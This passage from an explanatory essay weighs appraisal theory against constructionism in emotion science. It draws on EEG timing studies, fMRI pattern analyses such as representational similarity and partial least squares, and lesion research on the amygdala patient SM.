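This time the results only partly followed the predicted order, because both the outcome and power affected the EEG at 230 to 300 milliseconds. Gentsch and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the sequence hypothesis. They suggest that having no choice was itself a setback in this game, so the early response may have reflected any obstacle to the player, with separate evaluations following later. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also makes the theory harder to test, since nearly any loss of power can be described as a setback.

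The later interval, from 350 to 600 milliseconds, fits Scherer's theory better. When players had a choice, wins produced an average of 2.96 microvolts and losses 2.05 at one electrode over the back of the head. When they had no choice, the averages were 1.87 and 1.47, and the difference between wins and losses was not statistically significant across the electrodes tested. The effect of winning therefore depended on power, so the brain must have combined information about both by then. Scherer predicts that later checks will modify the results of earlier ones like this.

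Gentsch and colleagues report no such combination in the earlier interval, so they describe the processing there as parallel. But their figures leave some doubt about this. They list a test statistic of 5.91 for the early interaction between outcome and power, yet they count the effect of power alone as significant with a statistic of 5.15 and the same number of participants. One of the entries may be a misprint. If the interaction was real, the brain had already begun to combine information about outcome and power by 300 milliseconds.

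The results for control also fit Scherer's theory poorly. Scherer holds that people assess their own power only if the event is controllable, so power should have mattered most in the high-control blocks, but it mattered more in the low-control blocks. Rarity does not seem to explain the larger response to free choices there, because being denied a choice was equally rare in the high-control blocks and got no larger response than usual. Gentsch and colleagues suggest that players became more engaged when they unexpectedly had some power. They say that Scherer's account of how control affects power may need revision if others replicate the finding.

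None of these experiments varied who was responsible for an event or whether it broke a norm, two of the things that seem to matter most in Maria's case. They also used stimuli that appear all at once, whereas her colleague's sentence took a couple of seconds to say. If he had started with "You obviously", she might have registered the insult before she knew what it was about.

### Why a sequence is weak evidence

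Even a perfectly reliable sequence would not favour appraisal theory by much. The brain can tell whether a picture is new by comparing it with memory, but it has to recognise a hexagon and retrieve a rule learned a few minutes ago to tell whether the shape means that one has won money. Almost any theory of the mind would predict that the brain detects novelty first. Scherer bases his predicted order partly on logical considerations and on the brain's limited capacity, and constructionists can accept both without accepting that appraisals cause emotions.

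A better test would make a late check easy and an early one hard. Experimenters could signal power with a bright colour and use a line of text to convey whether the event helps or hinders. If the brain still distinguished help from hindrance first, ease of processing could not explain the order. The 2015 experiment comes a little closer to this than the others, since grey and black are probably at least as easy to tell apart as two shapes, and in that experiment the effect of power appeared about as early as the effect of the outcome.

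Work outside Scherer's group also suggests that the order depends on the material. *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*, a 2025 review, puts the first response to emotional significance at 100 to 150 milliseconds. But in an experiment by Okruszek and colleagues, reported in *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance*, the social content of a scene affected early responses, while only its emotional content affected late ones. The experiment's choice of electrodes was unusual, and the paper calls the order in which the brain processes different features an open question.

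### The brain's timetable and the body's

Answering Sander's question requires comparing when the brain and the body respond. The times below come mostly from the studies that Brosch and Sander review and from the gambling experiments.

| Time after the event | What happens | How researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100 ms | Responses to new and familiar things differ | EEG; recordings from the hippocampus and nearby cortex |
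| About 140 ms | The amygdala responds to emotional stimuli | Electrodes inside the brain |
| About 160 ms | Relevance to the task has an effect | EEG |
| 230–300 ms | Responses to wins and losses differ | EEG |
| 350–600 ms | Outcome and power have a combined effect | EEG |
| 300–400 ms after the matching EEG effect | Facial muscles respond | Electrodes on the face |
| Several seconds | Feedback arrives from the internal organs | Estimate by two of the 2012 commentators |

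*Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression Evoked by Visual, Auditory, and Olfactory Stimuli* assumes the figure for facial muscles, based on earlier data. If the figure is right, an evaluation of relevance at 160 milliseconds should show in the face at roughly 460 to 560 milliseconds. The heart takes longer to show a measurable change because a single beat lasts most of a second.

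The amygdala response that Pourtois and colleagues (2010) recorded at 140 milliseconds is therefore too early to be an interpretation of a bodily change caused by the same stimulus. It also occurred when the stimuli were irrelevant to the task and outside the focus of attention. This supports Sander's point. But Oya and colleagues (2002) recorded repeated bursts of fast activity in the amygdala, at about 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds, while people looked at emotional pictures. That is about five bursts a second, within the range of four to eight that researchers had suggested for repeated rounds of evaluation. The first response could help start a bodily change and later ones could help interpret it, in which case both of Sander's descriptions would be true at different moments.

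A brain response that comes first also doesn't necessarily cause what follows. An early amygdala response might be a side effect of noticing a picture, while some other region speeds up the heart.

Some evidence suggests that bodily responses follow the predicted order too. Delplanque, Grandjean and colleagues (2009) had people smell pairs of odours in which the second was either the same as the first or different. The odour's novelty affected facial muscles and heart rate before its pleasantness did. This is harder to dismiss than an EEG marker because it shows that an early distinction affects the body before a later one does. A constructionist can still say that a changed odour violates a prediction and that the body reacts to the violation.

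### What fMRI can resolve

fMRI cannot put these events in order. Two of the 2012 commentators, Christian Waugh and James Schirillo, pointed out that most analyses fit every response with a curve of the same shape and let only its height vary. They estimated that such an analysis captures activity from about the first second after a stimulus. Every brain event in the table falls within that second, so the scan adds them together. Blood vessels also react with different delays in different parts of the brain, and the region whose signal rises first may not have been active first.

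Brain imaging can show how long activity lasts. When Waugh and his colleagues let the duration of the modeled response vary, they found that the insula and regions along the brain's midline stayed active longer for more intense unpleasant pictures. If constructionists are right about what these regions do, both core affect and conceptualization may continue throughout an emotion. Waugh and Schirillo admitted that they did not know whether this supported constructionism. The meaning that the midline regions produce might change as anger develops, and a measure of duration would not show this change.

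Researchers can also use fMRI to study order if they space events far enough apart. If a warning comes ten seconds before a picture, a scan can separate the activity that follows the warning from the activity that follows the picture. This method is too slow to test Scherer's checks, but it can test whether the brain prepares for an emotion in advance.

### The constructionist reply

Constructionists have two answers to evidence about timing. The first is that emotions have no clear beginning, because core affect and conceptualization are always active and constrain each other. Maria's racing heart makes anger a more plausible interpretation, and that interpretation keeps her heart racing. Lindquist and colleagues added that signals start flowing back and forth between the cortex and deeper brain regions almost as soon as a person sees something, which makes it impractical to separate an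 incoming response from the brain's own contribution.

Sander's question still needs an answer, because whether the amygdala responds before the heart rate changes is a matter of fact, however one defines emotion. Mutual influence also doesn't make the order impossible to measure. If a door slams behind Maria, the sound affects some parts of her brain before others, even if all of them then influence one another.

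The second answer is prediction. In 2012, Lindquist and colleagues already held that the brain makes an initial guess about what its sensations mean in the current context, then quickly reduces the error between the guess and the input. Barrett's later theory is similar. As *A Systems View of Emotion in Socio-political Context* describes it, an emotion is the brain's best guess about what a situation means for the person, and the brain adjusts the guess if it proves wrong or unhelpful. If Maria's colleague has belittled her before, her brain may have started preparing for an insult when he raised his hand.

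This undermines Sander's premise that the brain can represent a bodily response only after the response has begun. A brain that predicts can represent a racing heart before the heart races. Lindquist and colleagues had already said that people can have core affect without a working peripheral nervous system, as long as past experience has taught the brain what bodily states are like. That also answers the objection from the commentators Glenn Weisfeld and Peter LaFreniere that feelings arise at once while feedback from the organs takes seconds.

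Very little evidence about timing could now count against constructionism, because the theory allows conceptualization to come before the bodily change, after it or along with it. Lindquist and colleagues say that either a shift in core affect or the priming of a concept can start an emotion. The EEG experiments also never measured when people categorized anything, so a marker of novelty at 95 milliseconds does not show that appraisal came before categorization.

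Two results would still be hard for a predictive version of constructionism to explain: an order of evaluation that stays the same whatever people expect, and an early response to relevance that expectation does not alter at all. The order should change with expectation because a brain that starts with a guess should take less time over whatever it has guessed correctly. Both results would count against the claim about prediction, but a constructionist could give up that claim and still hold that anger requires a concept.

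### Separating expectation from relevance

An experiment could test the two accounts against each other by independently varying what people expect and what matters to them. It would need to record heart rate and sweating in patients who already have electrodes in the amygdala.

Suppose patients see one of two abstract symbols on each trial and press a key as fast as they can. Quick presses earn money for one symbol and nothing for the other. The symbols swap roles halfway through, so their appearance cannot explain the results. A few seconds before each symbol appears, a cue indicates which one is coming and is right 80 percent of the time.

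Activity between the cue and the symbol would not do much to decide between the theories, because constructionists would call it prediction and appraisal theorists would say that the patient was evaluating the cue. The useful trials are those on which the cue is wrong. On some, the patient expects the symbol that pays and gets the one that doesn't, and on others the reverse happens. If both symbols appear equally often, the two kinds of trial are equally surprising, so surprise alone cannot explain a difference in activity between them.

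If the amygdala evaluates the symbol actually shown, its response at around 140 to 200 milliseconds should be larger when the paying symbol appears unexpectedly. The size of that response should also predict how much the patient's heart rate and sweating change over the next few seconds. If the first response mostly reflects the brain's prediction, it should be larger when the patient expected the paying symbol but did not see it, and this difference should reverse only after the brain has corrected the error.

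Constructionists would have to say in advance how long that correction takes. If they allow it to take less than 100 milliseconds, the two predictions become the same. Appraisal theorists would have to agree not to explain a contrary result by saying that the missing payment was itself the relevant event. That explanation would fairly describe how a disappointed patient feels, but allowing it would make the experiment pointless.

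A second experiment could test the role of categorization, which the EEG studies left out. Some people would read about anger and others about fear, to bring that concept to mind, and then everyone would face the same series of setbacks. If a primed concept can start an emotion, the two groups' bodily responses should differ from the beginning. On Scherer's theory, the concept should at first affect only what people call the feeling. But reading about an angry person may also make people feel more powerful, and appraisal theorists would expect that to change their bodily responses. The experimenter would therefore have to ask people how much power they thought they had, and compare people in the two groups who gave the same answer.

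## Which features best account for patterns of brain activity

EEG can show how soon the brain distinguishes a new event from a familiar one, but fMRI is better suited to showing which features of the event shape the response as a whole, because researchers can average the signal over several seconds and study its pattern across thousands of voxels. If appraisals produce the activity, events that people appraise alike should produce similar patterns, and ratings of relevance, agency or control should predict those patterns better than ratings of pleasantness and arousal.

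### Decoding, encoding and similarity analysis

A decoding model predicts a mental state from brain activity. Suppose Maria lies in a scanner and reads 100 short stories, 50 frightening and 50 infuriating. For each story, the scanner records a list of numbers, one per voxel. A program called a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the story "frightening" if the total passes a threshold. The researchers choose the weights using 80 of the stories and test the classifier on the other 20. If it labels 15 of them correctly, when guessing would get about 10, the patterns probably contain some information about the difference. Testing on new stories, as in cross-validation, is essential because with thousands of voxels there are nearly always weights that fit the first 80 stories perfectly, even if the patterns contain no such information.

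An encoding model works in the opposite direction. Researchers rate each story on a set of features and use the ratings to predict the activity of one voxel at a time:

activity = b₁ × relevance + b₂ × power + b₃ × agency + error

Researchers estimate the coefficients (b) from some of the stories, predict the voxel's activity for the rest and compare the predictions with the measurements. They can then replace the appraisal ratings with ratings of pleasantness and arousal and see which set predicts the activity better. Decoding makes such comparisons harder. If the characters in the infuriating stories usually have power and those in the frightening stories don't, a classifier for power will succeed even in a region that responds only to anger.

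In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how much each pair of events differs in brain activity and in ratings, then check whether the two sets of differences match. This method uses no weights. In an invented example, the events are a colleague's insult, a stranger pushing into a queue and a snarling dog, and the appraisals are whether someone is to blame and whether one has the power to respond.

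| Pair of events | Difference in brain activity | Difference in appraisals | Difference in pleasantness and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and queue-jumper | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Insult and dog | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Queue-jumper and dog | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The insult is most like the dog in pleasantness and arousal, since both are unpleasant and set the heart racing. It is most like the queue-jumper in appraisals, and also in brain activity. Kendall's tau is a common score for how well two rankings match. It is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Appraisals put the three pairs in the same order as brain activity does, so their tau is 1. The ranking by pleasantness and arousal matches on two of the three comparisons, so its tau is one third. This method has no weights to adjust, so using 38 features instead of two does not automatically raise the score.

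Pleasantness and arousal are, with good reason, the usual alternatives to appraisals. As Riberto, Pobric and Talmi (2019) explain in *The Emotional Facet of Subjective and Neural Indices of Similarity*, when people judge how similar emotional words or faces are, their judgements typically reduce to these two dimensions. These judgements alone do not establish whether the same is true of brain activity.

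### Classifiers for emotion categories

Most early pattern studies decoded emotion categories. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) had ten method actors induce nine emotional states in themselves in the scanner, including envy, lust and pride. A classifier identified a person's emotion well above chance, whether it was trained on that person's other trials or on other people's data.

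Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar (2015) trained classifiers on brain activity from 32 people as films and instrumental music produced six emotions and a neutral state. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* (Kragel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the accuracy of these classifiers tracked the experience of particular emotions independently of how pleasant or arousing people found them. In *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, Saarimäki, Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2016) classified six emotions that people felt during short films or mental imagery. Classifiers trained on one method also worked on the other, and classifiers trained on some people worked on others. The transfer between methods matters because a classifier that relied on, say, the darkness of frightening films should fail when people imagine something frightening.

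Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett objected in 2017 that such results do not support the existence of basic emotions. A classifier is a statistical summary and, like the average patterns from meta-analyses, need not describe any single instance. Suppose that half of all episodes of fear raise activity in region A by two units and do not affect region B, while the other half do the reverse, and that anger affects neither region. A classifier that adds the activity in the two regions and sets its threshold at one unit will identify every episode correctly, even though the average pattern for fear, one unit in each region, never occurs.

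The objection is sound, but it refutes only the claim that researchers have found a brain state that recurs whenever someone is afraid. Fear could still reliably differ from anger in the brain, as in the example, where every episode of fear has a total of two units and no episode of anger does. Constructionists can accept this weaker claim, and appraisal theorists can ask whether the episodes that involve region A differ from the others in some appraisal, such as whether the person could escape.

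In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020), Azari, Westlin, Kragel, Barrett and colleagues reanalysed scans of 16 people who had listened to 180 scenarios written to evoke fear, happiness or sadness. A classifier trained on these three emotion labels was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The researchers then removed the labels and had another program sort each person's scans into as many groups as the data supported. It found one group for eight people, two groups for six people and three groups for only two people. The groups mixed scenarios of all three kinds and did not match pleasantness or arousal either.

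If fear, happiness and sadness were the main divisions in the brain's activity, the program should have found them. But this kind of program finds the largest differences in the data, and those may have come from how attentive someone was or what the scenarios were about. The accuracy of 46 percent also suggests that the traces of emotion in these scans were faint. Azari and colleagues had checked that their method could find groups in simulated scans, even very noisy ones, but they accept that it might miss real categories because of measurement problems. They also point out that different classifier studies report inconsistent patterns for the same emotion, which is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to find one signature for each emotion.

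Decoding emotions from brain activity does not by itself separate appraisal theory from constructionism. A frightening film differs from an infuriating one in what is at stake, how it makes the body feel and which concept it brings to mind, and a classifier could use any of these differences. When a classifier can decode something from a region's activity, neuroscientists often infer that the region represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue against it. To learn what a classifier relied on, researchers have to describe the events in more detail than a single emotion word allows.

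### Stories and 38 appraisal features

Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, used 200 very short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one, a company announces huge payroll cuts, and the next day Naomi's boss asks her into his office and tells her to close the door. None of the examples they print names the emotion. People who read the stories online and chose among 20 emotion words picked the intended one 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance.

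Another 250 people rated the stories on 38 questions that the researchers derived from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally or by accident. The researchers compared these ratings with two simpler descriptions of each story, one covering how pleasant and arousing the situation was and the other how much the character felt each of six basic emotions. A classifier that used only the appraisal ratings, with no brain data, named the emotion of a new story correctly 57 percent of the time. This was significantly better than with either simpler description and not far below human readers' accuracy.

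Then 22 people read the stories in a scanner, with 13 seconds for each, and rated how intense the character's experience was. Skerry and Saxe focused on regions that are active when people think about what others believe and want. Activity in all of these regions distinguished the 20 emotions better than chance. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each description and individual participants' brain activity in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, where the results were clearest.

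| How the researchers described the stories | Dorsal part | Middle part |
|---|---|---|
| 38 appraisal features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pleasantness and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| How often readers confused the emotions | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 categories, all equally different | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Words used in the stories | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In both regions, the appraisal features matched brain activity significantly better than every alternative. The correlations are tiny partly because scans of one person are noisy. When the group's data were combined, the appraisal figures rose to 0.28 and 0.21. The fourth and fifth rows show that the appraisal features did not fit brain activity only because they distinguish the 20 emotions best. A description that separated all 20 emotions perfectly fitted much worse, so the appraisals must also have captured which emotions resemble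 one another.

The appraisal features had a consistent but small advantage over pleasantness and arousal, and they included pleasantness themselves. So the result means only that pleasantness and arousal are not enough, not that the brain ignores pleasantness. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where some appraisal theorists think the brain puts together the overall meaning of a situation, the words in the stories fitted the activity best. A list of features also leaves out the order of events. Skerry and Saxe note that eating a whole cake and then swearing to keep to a diet is quite different from doing them in the reverse order.

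The fact that participants were reading about other people matters more for the dispute between appraisal theory and constructionism. A reader can understand that Naomi is probably afraid without being afraid. Skerry and Saxe were studying the knowledge people use to work out what others feel, and they borrowed the 38 features because they assumed that this knowledge resembles the real causes of emotion. If it does, the results fit appraisal theory. But a constructionist would call this knowledge a set of emotion concepts, and many of the regions belong to the default network, where constructionists locate conceptualization. *Default mode network and emotion concepts*, from the online notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, cites the experiment as further evidence that this network represents emotion concepts.

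None of the rival descriptions represented constructionism as a whole, either. Pleasantness and arousal correspond to core affect, and no constructionist thinks that core affect alone distinguishes Naomi's fear from anger. The closest measure of concepts was how often readers confused one emotion word with another, but this shows only which concepts are close to each other and little about what they contain.

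### Films and six processes

In *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling*, Mohammadi, Van De Ville and Vuilleumier (2023) studied people's own emotions. Over four days, 20 young adults watched 40 film clips in a scanner. After each session they rewatched that day's clips, which paused after certain 12-second events (119 across all the clips) so that they could rate what they had felt and thought during the first viewing. They answered 32 questions about appraisals, action tendencies, expression, bodily sensations and feelings, taken from a questionnaire based on Scherer's component process model. The researchers also used heart rate and breathing rate.

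They analysed the data with partial least squares correlation, which looks for combinations of ratings that rise and fall with combinations of voxels. It starts from two tables, X for brain activity and Y for the ratings, in which each row stands for one person watching one event. There were 2,276 rows. Multiplying the tables gives a third:

R = YᵀX

Each entry in R shows how strongly one rating goes with one voxel. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then splits R into simpler parts:

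R = UΔVᵀ

The first column of U contains a weight for each rating, the first column of V contains a weight for each voxel, and the first number in Δ measures how strongly the two weighted sums vary together. No other choice of weights gives a stronger connection. The second columns give the strongest connection that remains, and so on. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times on shuffled data to test which connections were stronger than chance would produce, and found six.

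| Process | Share of covariance | Ratings that contribute most | Some regions with higher activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 19.0% | Feeling good and wanting the scene to continue | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, parts of the amygdala |
| Novelty | 11.0% | Sudden and unpredictable events | Visual and auditory cortex, hippocampus, part of the amygdala |
| Pleasure | 6.0% | Facial movements, warmth, intense and lasting good feeling | Areas that control and sense the face |
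| Goal monitoring | 5.1% | Expectations, goals and attention | Temporal pole, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex |
| Concern for others | 4.6% | Importance to someone else, a lump in the throat | Default network |
| Approach or avoidance | 3.4% | Broken norms, attention and an urge to attack, with some good feeling | Amygdala, ventromedial prefrontal cortex |

Together the six account for 49.1 percent of the covariance between ratings and brain activity, not half of all brain activity. Most activity during a film is unrelated to any of the 32 questions, and these percentages exclude it.

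Several of the processes look like Scherer's appraisals, and the regions for novelty match those that Wong and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. But Mohammadi and colleagues state that they started from the component model and did not aim to confirm it over other theories. Every question came from that model, so the analysis could only find combinations of the model's features. If the brain's response depended mostly on which earlier experiences a scene reminded people of, as a constructionist might expect, none of the questions would have measured that directly.

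In the one comparison they ran, the researchers kept only the questions about feelings and found two processes, pleasantness and arousal. These accounted for much less of the covariance than the full set did, as expected, since there were only six such questions and all of them were also in the full set. More interestingly, arousal disappeared as a separate process once the other questions were included. This fits poorly with the idea that core affect consists of pleasantness and arousal, though the researchers had lost much of their data on sweating, a common measure of arousal. Barrett and Wager have also co-written a paper that divides arousal into several varieties, so constructionists may accept that it isn't a single dimension.

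The researchers named the processes afterwards, and the names are their interpretations. They label the sixth process "avoidance" in one place and associate it with approach and curiosity in another. They also say their results support componential models in general, in which they include constructionism.

### Thirty-four categories and fourteen dimensions

The best evidence for emotion categories comes from a study that used a much larger set of events. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, scanned five people while they watched 2,181 short silent videos. Other people had already rated the videos on 34 emotion categories, including awe, nostalgia and awkwardness, and on 14 broader dimensions. These dimensions included pleasantness, arousal and some that resemble appraisals, such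 as certainty, safety and effort.

Horikawa and colleagues built encoding models from both sets of ratings. The categories predicted activity better in 368 of 370 brain regions, and the dimensions did not do significantly better in any. The researchers also decoded a video's ratings from brain activity and used them to identify which of two videos a person had been watching. They were right 81.9 percent of the time with the categories and 68.7 percent with the dimensions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only 14 categories, chosen at random, they were still right 75.4 percent of the time, so the larger number of categories explains some of the advantage but not all of it.

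One study compared how well emotion categories and descriptions of the objects and topics in each video predicted brain activity, since a video that evokes disgust is likely to show certain kinds of things. The visual cortex responded mainly to what the videos showed. In several frontal and parietal regions, many of them in the default network, the emotion categories predicted activity better than the descriptions did.

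This result does not necessarily contradict Skerry and Saxe, who found that appraisals did better than categories, because the two experiments compared different sets of features. Skerry and Saxe used 38 appraisal features but only six rated emotions, and their 20-category model treated all emotions as equally different from one another. Horikawa and colleagues used 34 categories, on which each video could score high or low, but only 14 dimensions. In each experiment, the more detailed description fitted brain activity better. Horikawa and colleagues concede that a set of appraisals specific enough to distinguish dozens of emotions would carry the same information as their categories, but they think researchers have yet to establish such a set.

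A constructionist could take the success of the categories as evidence that concepts shape brain activity. But the ratings were averages from other people, so the categories may not match what anyone in the scanner experienced. Horikawa and colleagues also acknowledge that the activity may partly reflect what viewers thought someone else would feel.

### When two sets of features overlap

Asking which set of features predicts brain activity better can be misleading, because the sets may predict the same part of it. Suppose that appraisal features explain 20 percent of the variance in a region's activity, emotion concepts explain 18 percent, and a model with both explains 22 percent. The contributions are then:

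- appraisals alone: 22 − 18 = 4 points;
- concepts alone: 22 − 20 = 2 points;
- shared: 20 + 18 − 22 = 16 points.

Nearly three quarters of what the models explain could belong to either appraisals or concepts, although reporting only the first two figures would make appraisals appear to have done better. The same overlap would appear whether appraisals led people to apply a concept, concepts guided their appraisals, or both simply reflected what happened in the story.

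Even the four points are uncertain. If concepts produce all of the activity but raters agree less about concepts than about appraisals, the concept ratings will be a poor measure of the real cause. The appraisal ratings will then capture some of what the concept ratings miss and seem to make a separate contribution. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable both sets of ratings are before they interpret a small difference.

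In real data, the categories and dimensions also overlap heavily. Horikawa and colleagues could predict only 1.8 percent more voxels when they added the 14 dimensions to the 34 categories, but 75.9 percent more when they added the categories to the dimensions. The dimensions therefore added almost nothing to what the categories could already predict. Azari and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of the same collection of videos, using the 14 dimensions to predict which of nine emotions people had mostly chosen for each video. The predictions were correct 47 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

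The same model could include more kinds of features. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging*, a review of research with films and similar material, divides the features of a viewer's emotional response into five groups: how the emotion starts (including appraisals), bodily sensation, behaviour, affective dimensions and emotion categories. A model with all five could show what each adds to the others, as long as researchers chose events on which the groups differ.

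### Why ratings favour neither theory

The overlap is more than a technical problem, because both theories predict it. According to Lindquist, the concept of anger in many Western cultures includes blocked goals and broken norms. Someone who rates how far a remark blocked Maria's goals and broke a norm is therefore describing much of what a constructionist means by the concept. For an appraisal theorist, "anger" is shorthand for the pattern of appraisals the remark produced, so a rating of anger is also a rough rating of those appraisals. If the appraisal ratings predict brain activity better than the category ratings, a constructionist can say that they describe the concept in more detail. An appraisal theorist can explain the opposite result by saying that 14 or 38 appraisals were too few.

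The location of brain activity doesn't help decide between the theories either. *More than labels*, a study of how the brain represents emotion words, notes that regions with information about emotion categories overlap with regions that process the meanings of words in general. Skerry and Saxe could not tell whether the regions they studied represented emotions in particular or held general knowledge that people also use to understand emotions.

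Research in 2026 has continued to focus on concepts. Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way* (2026) describes how Yumeng Ma, Kragel and colleagues used people's ratings of film clips and brain scans of viewers to look for a mental map of emotions, with pleasantness and bodily arousal as its two directions. The hippocampus carried more information about which emotion a scene involved, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex carried more about how emotions were related, for instance that anger is closer to fear than to happiness. Results from an artificial neural network that had learned the same relations suggested that part of the hippocampus makes broad distinctions, such as between good and bad, while the back of it makes finer ones. This evidence about how the brain organises emotion knowledge fits constructionism well. But the study did not test whether appraisals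 would explain the same activity, and under appraisal theory people also need such knowledge to name what they feel.

Averaged ratings are also a problem for appraisal theory because they hide differences in what an event means to different people, such as the Argentine and French players in the World Cup final. Mohammadi and colleagues avoided this by asking the people they scanned. But those people answered after the emotion was over, so knowing that a scene had made them sad could have influenced what they said had caused the sadness.

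Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the appraisals themselves, as Gentsch and colleagues did when they gave players a choice or took it away. They can also compare events that share an emotion word, such as the two angry memories that each participant relived in Gündem and colleagues' study. If the participants had also rated who was to blame in each memory and whether they could have done anything about it, the researchers could have tested whether the two memories produced more similar brain patterns in people who rated them alike. To compare the two theories, constructionists would have to name a measure of their own, such as how strongly each memory reminds the person of the same earlier experiences, and predict that it would better account for the similarity in brain patterns.

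## What brain damage, stimulation and emotion words change

Even if appraisal ratings predicted brain activity better than any rival measure, that activity might accompany an emotion without helping to produce it. Studies of brain damage and stimulation can help test whether it does, because they show what happens when a process is missing or disturbed.

Interfering with a brain process can also separate theories that predict the same scan. Constructionists and Scherer both expect the regions for conceptualization to be active when Maria is angry, but only constructionism implies that losing the concept of anger would stop her from feeling angry.

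| What the person loses | Prediction of causal appraisal theory | Prediction of constructionism |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance detection | Events stop producing bodily changes, action tendencies and feelings, whatever the emotion | Weaker responses to striking or puzzling things, but core affect from other sources can still become any emotion |
| Emotion concepts | Insults and threats still produce different responses, which the person cannot name | Insults and threats both feel unpleasant, but neither becomes anger or fear |

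In 2012 Lindquist and colleagues wrote that conceptualization can itself produce appraisals, in the descriptive sense of the word. Constructionists should therefore also expect someone who has lost the concept of anger to be less inclined to see an insult as unfair or as the speaker's fault. On Scherer's theory, those judgements come before the concept and should survive its loss.

Brain damage rarely provides such a clean test. It usually affects more than one process, and a process may continue in tissue that survived.

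### Snakes, spiders and a haunted house

The best-known patient is a woman called SM. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare disorder, has badly damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe their attempts to frighten her in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*.

SM had said for years that she hated snakes and spiders. But in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes. She asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger one, although the shop assistant kept warning her that the larger snakes could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. At a Halloween haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors and scared one of the monsters by poking it in the head. She reported no fear there, only excitement like that of a rollercoaster ride. Frightening film clips also caused her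 almost no fear, though other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust.

For three months SM also rated her emotions several times a day. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to six of the 50 emotion terms: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. People had held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid.

These results fit the locationist hypothesis better than they fit appraisal theory or constructionism. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala's role in producing emotion is specific to fear, although the low ratings for guilt and shame suggest that the loss may be a little wider. In Scherer's theory, every emotion begins with detecting relevance, so someone who couldn't detect it should have lost anger and disgust too. Constructionists have a similar problem, because the snakes plainly fascinated SM,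 and Feinstein and colleagues found her behaviour hard to reconcile with the idea that the amygdala is critical for detecting salience.

An appraisal theorist can say that SM detected relevance with other parts of her brain and had lost only the ability to evaluate things as dangerous. That is possible, but it implies something close to the fear module that Sander, Grafman and Zalla rejected.

SM's reaction to the haunted house is also awkward for constructionists, because she was highly aroused in a place designed to frighten people and she had the concept of fear. She said, for example, that most people would find the films scary. Adolphs and colleagues, in *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, also found that damage to both amygdalae impairs the recognition of frightened faces but largely spares verbal knowledge about fear. A constructionist can answer that SM's arousal was pleasant, so excitement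 was the better concept for it. But then something had made the arousal pleasant before she categorized it, and an appraisal theorist would call that an evaluation.

### Panic without an amygdala

Feinstein and colleagues had predicted that fear starting inside the body would not need the amygdala. In 2013 Feinstein and others tested this with SM and identical twins BG and AM, who have the same disease. Each took one deep breath of gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which can briefly make people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy participants. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes the three patients gasping for air and trying to rip off their masks.

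Carbon dioxide acts on the brain as well as the body, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that speeds up the heart and acts mainly outside the brain (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both twins became anxious. BG had a panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy women. Neither twin reported more anger, disgust or happiness.

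These findings refute the claim that all fear depends on the amygdala, but both constructionist and appraisal theories can explain them. A constructionist would say that the gas and the drug caused intense core affect, and that the women used an intact concept to interpret it as panic. An appraisal theorist would say that people evaluate suffocation as they do any other event. It is sudden and urgent, it threatens survival, and the person can do little about it. Khalsa and colleagues mention cognitive appraisal as one mechanism that might have contributed to the anxiety.

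The participants' responses before the gas arrived are better evidence of what the amygdala does. Many of the healthy participants began to sweat, and their hearts sped up, just before they inhaled, but the patients showed no such fear. This is relevant to Sander's question of whether the amygdala helps to start a bodily response or only interprets one. If it only interpreted the body's signals, the patients' hearts should have sped up in anticipation and their panic should have been weaker. The reverse happened, which supports Sander, at least for threats that people can see coming. However, the evidence comes from three people, and the amygdala may do some of both. AM, for instance, noticed the effects of isoproterenol late and felt no breathlessness at doses that made every healthy participant breathless.

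The result doesn't refute predictive constructionism. On that view, the patients had lost part of the ability to prepare their bodies for something they expected. An appraisal theorist would say they had failed to evaluate the mask and the coming gas as a threat.

### Can other parts of the brain compensate?

Barrett thinks researchers have made too much of SM. *Patient SM*, part of the online notes to her book, lists many exceptions to SM's fearlessness. SM recognises fear in voices and postures, and in faces too if someone directs her attention to the eyes. She avoids doctors and dentists because of past pain. She says she worries, though she doesn't call it fear. Her brain also has abnormalities outside the amygdala, in areas strongly connected to it.

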